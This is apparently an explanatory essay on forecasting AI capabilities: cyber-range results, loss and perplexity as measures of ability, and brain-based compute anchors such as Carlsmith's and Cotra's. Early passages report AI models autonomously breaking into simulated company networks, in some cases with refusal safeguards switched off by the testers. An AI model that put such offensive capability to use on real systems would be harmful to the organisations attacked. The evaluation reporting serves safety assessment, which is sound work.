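Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen computer security tests into one index, built in much the same way as its general index, and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the line would have given a date of about November for a model this good. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

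That result mostly concerns exploiting known flaws. The evidence on finding new ones is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

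In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz disputes that any trend broke. He argues that Mythos is about as good as one should expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, although he considers the renewed ability to build larger models itself a break. If he is right, a forecast that accounted for size might have succeeded where one based only on the date failed. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model.

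AISI had to revise its trend estimate even before these models arrived. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security reports in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend too. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

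### The Zero Energy network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder exercises with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that its designers planted for an attacker to find. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the exercise is meant to test whether a model can discover a way in by itself.

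Three OpenAI models attempted Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an abrupt jump in success between them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

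The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the public versions would not behave the same way. As Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with a security team would be a harder target. Twelve successes in a row are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a model that failed twelve times in a row might still succeed in up to 22 per cent of attempts.

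The change looks less sudden on graded tests. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, shows that success rose from 14 per cent with the first model to 63 per cent with the second on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the grades may not match how difficult the challenges are for models. On another of Irregular's tests, which requires a complete attack, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

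GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had a good deal of the skill that Zero Energy requires, even though it scored zero there. This is the scoring effect again, at the scale of a company network. A forecaster who had seen the model's graded results could reasonably have expected a stronger model to get further into the network. To predict which model would first get all the way through, the forecaster would have needed to know how much each skill was about to improve and how much improvement the network required.

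AISI had built the network and knew its defences in detail. It still expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

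## Loss as a measure of general ability

A developer who cannot say which computer networks a new model will be able to break into might still hope to forecast its general ability. Loss is an obvious candidate because developers already know how to forecast it. If general ability depended only on loss, forecasting loss would also forecast general ability, and the trouble with individual tests would matter much less. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that the field use loss in roughly this way. Less than two weeks later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published figures that count against his proposal.

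### Prediction as compression

The proposal relies on an old result that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Compressing a text means writing it in fewer bits while still letting someone else recover it exactly. Greene explains that a word's surprisal is the smallest number of bits that can encode the word for a reader who has the same model. Arithmetic coding can encode even a long text to within a couple of bits of the total surprisal of its words.

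Arithmetic coding works by narrowing an interval. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the weaker model from the tea example and have both seen the words "She poured the tea into the". The sender starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each possible next word a share of them equal to its probability. "Cup" has a probability of 1/4, so the sender keeps the quarter that belongs to "cup". The sender then divides that quarter among the words that could follow, keeps the half that belongs to "and", and does the same for "sat" and "down". The interval that remains has a width of

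1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/256.

Specifying an interval that narrow takes about 8 bits, the sum of the four surprisals (2 + 1 + 3 + 2). The sender transmits a number inside the interval. The receiver runs the same model, finds that the number falls in the share for "cup", and repeats the procedure until the sentence is complete. With the stronger model, the last interval is 1/32 wide, and the message needs only about 5 bits. The length of a compressed text is therefore its loss per token times the number of tokens, so training a model to lower its loss also makes it a better compressor.

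Strictly speaking, the receiver also needs the model, so its size should count too. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a program that compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105,388,353 bytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte of text, including the decoder and a 4.33-megabyte starting model. The full model has 163 million parameters, about one four-hundredth of Chinchilla's, and trains on the text while compressing it. The receiver's copy repeats the same training, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the trained parameters. In September 2026 the program took second place on a compression benchmark that has run for more than twenty years, so good compression of one text can evidently come from training on that text.

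General ability is more likely to matter when the text is new and varied. Suppose a model reaches "4,827 + 3,516 =" in a document it has never seen. If it cannot add and treats every four-digit number as equally likely, it needs about 13 bits to encode the answer. If it can add, it needs almost none. A large collection of text contains many such places, in chemistry and law as well as arithmetic, and a model can save bits at each of them by learning something the writer knew. A much better compressor is therefore plausibly also more intelligent, but this needs evidence from actual models, because the mathematics proves only the part about code lengths.

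### Compression and test scores in 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took 31 open models from many organisations, 12 of them specialised in programming or mathematics, and measured how well each one compressed web pages, code and mathematics papers. They used only recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They compared each model's compression with its average scores on 12 tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

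The relationship was close to a straight line. In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was around −0.95, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a falling line. Scores were typically 2 to 4 percentage points off the line. Earlier researchers had found such links within a single series of models, which share most of their design. Huang and colleagues found one across models that differed in size, tokenizer, training data and even architecture.

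This seems to conflict with Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found that scores followed a clean line with loss on only 18 of 46 tests. Part of the difference is that Huang and colleagues averaged several tests in each area, which smooths out oddities in individual tests, although they report that most of their individual tests followed a line too. Another difference is that they included only well-trained models and left out those in which the abilities had yet to emerge, because the scores of such models are noisy. Their line therefore begins after an ability has appeared, and cannot be used to predict when a missing ability will emerge.

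Two other choices limit how well the result applies today. Huang and colleagues studied only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. One reason they gave was the common belief at the time that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and keeps roughly the same amount afterwards. They revised their paper in August 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models the next month. They also gave every model a context window of 1,900 tokens, which is enough for short questions but far less than an agent uses when it works for hours.

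Even on short questions, lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two invented models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The cautious model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets eight right. The confident model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the last, so it gets nine right. The cautious model still has the lower loss, measured as average surprisal, at 0.68 bits against 1.01, because the confident model's one mistake adds about 10 bits to its total. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) states the general condition that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match its confidence.

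### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22, 2026, in support of using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki's central claim is that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A measure based on perplexity could therefore serve as a common benchmark for general intelligence. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also sees practical advantages in using loss. It does not max out the way tests do, it may give early warning of abilities that no test covers, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

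The first advantage matters because recent models have quickly outgrown METR's tasks and AISI's networks. Loss can keep separating better models from worse ones until it nears the entropy of the text.

OpenAI reports its losses in nats per token, so perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values in Pachocki's post, and 机器之心 gives the values for the two latest models.

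| OpenAI model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76. Someone who knew in 2022 that perplexity would fall from 2.7 to 2.1 could not have worked out that models would start producing original mathematics within that range.

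Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers may not even be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People outside OpenAI could not have done so, because the company had kept the values secret, but the remark is a stronger criticism of OpenAI's own researchers, who had the numbers all along. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki had called large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and had said that the field lacks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. Now that the curve is public, anyone can register a prediction of what a model at 0.70 will do, and a good record of such predictions would be the best answer to Yudkowsky.

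### What the curve is measured on

Several people questioned the published figures. One objection is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a file of code is 900 nats. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into only 950, the loss is about 0.95, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. An uncorrected difference of 5 per cent would be about twice the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss before 2026, so the company's models may have been getting better at predicting code in years when the curve looks almost flat.

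The same effect distorts comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models and would make them look closer to any shared limit. Three people at OpenAI answered that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet and that adjusting for tokens is easy. They are right about the adjustment, which Huang and colleagues made by dividing loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

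The test text is a harder problem because each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can neither repeat the measurement nor put the two curves on one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays Kaplan's advice that only the slopes are comparable, but even these depend on the unit. In percentage terms, OpenAI's loss fell by 26 per cent from GPT-3.5 to its November model, and Anthropic's fell by a similar 28 per cent from Claude 1 (0.313) to its own unreleased November model (0.225). But the lowest achievable loss may differ between the two kinds of code, in which case equal percentages would mean different amounts of progress.

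Another objection, from Toby Ord, is that developers now emphasize code more in training, so loss on a company's code could fall without a matching gain elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on open models by measuring each one's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one collection did well on the others, and the choice of collection hardly affected Ivanov's results. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but it doesn't show whether the objection applies to OpenAI's private sample, which the company describes as small.

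Neither curve includes training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness and is struck by how well loss still correlates with the performance people notice. He would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis, however, because without it outsiders can see when each model reached its loss but not how many operations that took.

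### A bend in loss without a bend in ability

In METR's two-line fit to OpenAI's data, loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. The data cover only 13 models, and Cotra and Denain left the unreleased November model out of the fit. The steepness of the recent fall is uncertain, since other ways of fitting the trend make it four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

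With the recent rate, one can guess when OpenAI will reach the range that Pachocki singled out. Its best model stood at 0.732 in November, so reaching 0.70 would take

(0.732 − 0.700) / 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years,

or about two and a half months, which points to early February 2027. Reaching 0.68 would take about four months. If the recent rate is only four times the old one, 0.70 is more than four months away, and if it is ten times the old one, less than two. At the old rate it would have taken about a year and a half. All these dates assume that OpenAI keeps training larger or better models without a pause. So the date is open to a rough forecast, but the forecast gives no hint of what the model will be able to do when it gets there.

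If loss tracked general ability closely, a sharp bend in one should appear in the other. METR looked for a matching bend in two capability indexes, Epoch AI's and its own, and found none. The points on such indexes are arbitrarily spaced, but that is not enough to explain the missing bend. Any smooth rescaling of an index multiplies its slopes just before and just after February 2026 by nearly the same factor, so it could not remove a sevenfold change in slope.

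Scores on the indexes did start rising faster, but at other times. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, looks at each company separately and finds that only OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025.

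Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived during that period and the models' abilities began to improve faster, but neither change was visible in the loss curve. In 2026, loss began to fall several times faster, while the indexes kept rising at about the same rate as before.

In a possible explanation published by METR on December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a large number of tokens. Better use of tokens can raise test scores without lowering loss, and both indexes let models write as much as they like before answering. Suppose that in 2025 better use of long reasoning added 14 points to a company's index value and better prediction added none, and that in 2026 better use of long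 reasoning added 4 points and better prediction added 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, but loss would fall only in 2026.

This explanation would fit what OpenAI has seen internally. Pachocki wrote in September that with better pretraining, models were becoming much smarter even when they did not reason in words. The explanation is still a guess, and METR presents it in a research note that went through less review than its reports, as Techkoll explains. It could be tested by making every model since 2022 answer immediately, without reasoning in words first. If the explanation is right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 should have barely affected them.

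### Equal loss, unequal ability

The most direct test of loss as a measure of general ability is to compare what models with the same loss can do. Kaplan did this on December 4, using OpenAI's published losses, Anthropic's own losses, and AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The values below are from Kaplan's charts, as reproduced by 机器之心.

| Model | Loss (on its own company's code) | AECI |
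|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss changes by 0.002. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so the gain is equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress. Kaplan attributes it to large-scale reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect because developers measure it on the pretrained model. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a rule that blocked models with a loss of 0.89 or lower would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

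Anthropic has an interest in this argument because any such rule would apply to its own models. It also tested Claude models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in the public one, so comparisons between the two companies are unreliable. The comparisons that matter here are within one company, and independent figures support them. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06 on its public index.

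Reversals also occur among the newest models. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September, has a worse loss (0.243) but a slightly better AECI (177.4).

Lower loss often goes with higher ability when the later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both date from before OpenAI's models routinely reasoned at length, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, is 10 points ahead. Across Anthropic's three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225 while the index value rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3, a gain of 10.5 points. The index value also rose by 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although loss did not fall.

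A defender of loss could answer that it measures a model's potential. On this view, o3 shows what reinforcement learning can draw out of an existing base model, and a base model with a given loss can yield only so much. This may be correct, but it would help someone looking for a ceiling only if there were a known limit to how much training can draw out, and there is no sign of one in the published record. OpenAI kept improving its models for almost three years at nearly constant loss. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, yet GPT-5.5 was among the best hacking models in the world in the spring of 2026.

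### How much ability grows at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to put a number on this growth. The data cover 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and about a trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model, adjusted so that the tokenizer made no difference, and fitted a formula of this form:

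index value = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the number of points that models gain each year at the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the yearly gain at the same loss was about 52 per cent of theirs, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

The formula predicts that a model from the end of the period will score about 10 points higher than a model from the start with the same loss. After three years the difference would be almost 21 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Anyone who set a minimum loss to cap ability would have to keep raising that minimum, just as a government that caps training compute would have to keep lowering its cap.

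The formula uses loss and release date together to account for 90 per cent of the variation in index values among the 19 models, so this figure does not measure how much loss explains alone. The release date stands in for everything besides loss that improved over those eighteen months, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed at the tests themselves. Ivanov chose the constants using these same 19 models, and nobody has yet tested the formula on later ones.

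Ivanov doubts that the 52 per cent will apply directly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into later training. Growth at fixed loss could then speed up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points at fixed loss in the eight months between June 2024 and February 2025, which suggests that growth can be faster than 6.9 points a year. This is weak evidence about the rate, because it covers only three models and uses a different version of the index, but it counts against treating a limit on loss as a ceiling on ability.

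In principle, a model can have a high loss and still be very capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token that contains a Z, so the first Z in the test text has infinite surprisal, and so its loss, which is the average surprisal, is infinite too. The model could still be brilliant at chemistry. No developer would train such a model by accident, but because it could exist, no theorem can derive an upper limit on ability from a high loss. A limit would have to come from the relation between loss and ability that researchers have observed in models trained in the usual ways, and that relation changed when developers began to train models to reason.

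## Estimates from the brain and limits from theory

All trends that link compute, loss and ability come from existing models, and a new training method can change them. Brains, mathematics and physics offer evidence that does not depend on those models. To support a ceiling on ability, this evidence would have to show that a certain amount of training compute is too little for a dangerous ability, whatever the training method. Most work in this area instead addresses how much compute would be enough.

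### From neurons to operations

If we knew how much the human brain computes, we would know one amount of computation that suffices for general intelligence. Carlsmith tried to estimate the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. The estimate is in FLOP per second, a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

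Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that brain cells send one another.

- The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which connect at 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses.
- A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100, but spikes cost energy, and an average of only 1.8 a second would take more than the whole brain normally consumes.
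- Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.
- In the simplest model, an arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations per arrival, in case the real effect is more complicated.

The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. In a companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second per neuron for this, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. Learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals might increase the total, but Carlsmith's best guess is that they would not add much.

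One cross-check on estimates of the brain's computing power starts with a program that recognises images. The program uses about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 per second at the human rate of ten images a second. Suppose that a program as good as a person would need a hundred times as many, or 10^12 per second. Suppose also that people use 1 per cent of their visual cortex for this task, and that the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The task then uses between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls two of these assumptions "very made-up".

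Much higher figures are possible. One detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain, and a simulation that followed every molecule would need about 10^43. Neuroscientists do not yet know how much of this detail matters. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

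Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. Neither figure is a minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in a bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### One lifetime or all of evolution

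Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 by age 30. Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26. Hoffmann and colleagues used 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train Chinchilla in 2022, close to the central estimate of 10^24. Chinchilla was nowhere near able to do a researcher's job, so that many operations do not produce this ability with every training method.

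Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares training such a model with six quantities, most of them from biology. Epoch AI summarises the estimates, which assume the training methods of 2020.

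| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs by the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
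| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The lifetime figure in the table includes an upward adjustment. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Cotra started from 10^24, the product of speed and time, and then raised it, partly because the machines people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The anchors therefore span seventeen orders of magnitude with the unadjusted lifetime figure and thirteen with the adjusted one.

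The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they depend on this formula:

training compute = operations per second × horizon × number of examples

The horizon is the amount of experience a developer needs to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for grammatical English but years for the ability to run a research programme, because it takes that long to find out whether the programme worked. Cotra assumes that the model performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With the scaling constants from one of Cotra's examples, a model of that size needs about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, so a one-second horizon gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A one-year horizon multiplies that by about thirty million. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second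 to several years plausible.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm. A few hundred million years is about 10^16 seconds, so a total of 10^41 operations implies roughly 10,000 operations per second for each animal. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* disputes some readers' view that this amount would surely be enough, because the figure covers the animals' brains but not their environment. A developer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate food, weather and predators, which could take more computation than simulating the brains.

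### Do brains and machines use compute alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. In a written conversation in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed a comparison with energy. Brains and computers both use power, but nobody would work out the power supply for a chess computer from the 20 watts that a grandmaster's brain consumes, because engineers know in detail how each uses power. In Yudkowsky's view, the same comparison looks reasonable for computing operations only because nobody yet knows how a general intelligence would use them. He thought that anyone who learned how the first such machine worked would stop treating the brain as a guide to its needs.

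Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that more knowledge would always push in this direction. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time, and Ngo had once been persuaded that AI might make a similar jump. After studying the details, Ngo came to think that the rise of human culture explained part of the human jump and that AI training would have no equivalent.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the criticisms, including that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the calculation assumes. He valued the anchors because they show when compute will be so plentiful that a continued absence of transformative AI would be surprising. Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could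 imagine needing, and Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about half.

This bound gives a date by which transformative AI will probably have arrived, but it doesn't rule out a much earlier arrival. Someone looking for a safe amount of compute would need a lower bound instead. Karnofsky writes that a breakthrough in algorithm design, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might make most of the estimated computation unnecessary.

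### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median date was around 2050, which now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces most of the error to the assumed growth rate of effective compute. Cotra and a later version of the model put it at about 3.6-fold a year, but according to figures from Epoch AI it was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is the difference between a factor of about 600 and one of about 140,000. The forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of chips, but they expected better methods to add about 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. Cotra had based the assumption about methods mainly on one study of image recognition and had said it was the least researched part of the model. With the corrected numbers, the later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

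Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and one parameter was wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* instead credits Yudkowsky, who had expected transformative AI sooner. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no basis in reality, the product has none either, and averaging it with other estimates does not help. The essay's main evidence that the method for producing guesses had gone wrong is the evolution anchor, in which most of the computation counted took place in worms.

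Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. This is a good defence of the average, but it doesn't help set a bound, because a bound depends on the lowest amount of compute that could work, which an average doesn't show.

The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* describes their use of run-time compute as the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had said would upset the calculation. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm. For a compute limit, the size of the error matters more than whether the change counts as a new paradigm. An overseer who relied on Cotra's growth rate would have underestimated five years of progress by a factor of more than 200.

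Nobody has tested the anchors, because nobody has yet trained a model that is transformative in Cotra's sense. Comparing them with current models is also difficult, since the anchors count operations using 2020 methods. If methods have improved threefold a year for six years, a run of 10^26 operations today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 methods. At sixfold a year, it is equivalent to almost 5 × 10^30, within a factor of about twenty of the short-horizon anchor. Today's models could therefore be far below that anchor or close to it, depending on how fast methods have improved.

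### Brain-scale training in practice

Jacob Cannell, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks the lowest anchor is nearly right. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in thirty years and argues that networks trained with that much compute "already capture much" of human intelligence, though not all of it. Cannell predicted that human-level AI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

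On this view, the general principles of learning are fairly simple, and evolution found them more than once. A learner needs a flexible design, a training method that works, and a great deal of compute. This gives more hope of relating compute to ability than Yudkowsky's view does, but even Cannell does not expect equal compute to give equal abilities. A person takes in perhaps 10 tokens a second, or about 10 billion in thirty years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, and Cannell suggests that GPT-4 may have trained on as many as a thousand human lifetimes of text. A developer can use the same number of operations to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or a model a hundredth of the size on a hundred lifetimes. The second stores far more facts than any person knows, but Cannell thought it still lacked much of an expert's ability to handle new problems.

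Events since 2023 have partly supported Cannell. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than about five times the operations estimated for GPT-4 to train, and models of this generation can finish programming tasks that take a person days. But none of the models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The brain may still be ahead on other measures. Cannell points out that it moves about one byte through memory per operation, whereas graphics chips move a hundred to a thousand times fewer bytes per operation.

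In a discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an earlier essay, Cannell wrote that about a thousand graphics chips would be enough to run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model, and that the only obstacle to training one is not knowing enough about the brain's algorithms. If Cannell is right, a ceiling based on the brain could disappear once researchers learn more about those algorithms, without anyone building a larger computer.

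### What other species show

If intelligence rose steadily with brain size, one could treat animals as a series of small models and extrapolate to larger ones. The most natural reading of the human case supports this. Cannell describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain made larger. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about three times as long to learn before adulthood, so it gets roughly ten times as much training compute. On this account, that was enough for language to appear, which let people pass on what they learned.

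The line fails outside the primates. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and has about 257 billion neurons to our 86 billion. A raven has only about 2 billion neurons but solves some puzzles as well as an ape. Counting only the neurons in the cerebral cortex restores part of the pattern, because the elephant has fewer than 6 billion there and a person has about 16 billion. But the long-finned pilot whale has more than 30 billion. Researchers also chose the cortex after seeing that whole-brain counts ranked the species in the wrong order, so the cortical count is weak evidence about the next case.

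Even among primates, the comparison gives developers little reassurance. Compute commonly grows by a factor of ten from one generation of AI models to the next. If the same factor separates animals that use simple tools from animals that build rockets, then abilities can change enormously while brain size follows a steady trend.

Yudkowsky draws roughly this lesson in the conversation with Ngo. Human history contains at least one threshold, whether it was communication, culture or something else, and Yudkowsky expects the history of AI to contain others that nobody can name in advance. Ngo answers that people will make such thresholds less abrupt by doing whatever AI systems can't yet do. Early humans had no cleverer species to learn culture from, so they gained nothing from culture until they could create it themselves. AI systems train on human culture from the start. This is a good reason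 to expect the first effects of AI to be more gradual, but it doesn't give an amount of training compute below which a model must lack a given ability.

### How long a model can pass for a human writer

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for human-level work without using the brain. Their method is based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They reason that if a model can write scientific papers that no judge can distinguish from real ones, it can probably do the intellectual work of writing them.

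An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write each word. If people continue with "cup" half of the time and the model a quarter of the time, seeing "cup" doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. Words that are more likely to come from the model lower those odds. When a person wrote the text, the average evidence per token for the right answer, in nats, equals the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, which is the part of the loss above the floor.

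A judge who begins with even odds and wants to be 99 per cent sure needs odds of 99 to 1, which is about 4.6 nats of evidence. So

tokens needed ≈ 4.6 / (loss − entropy)

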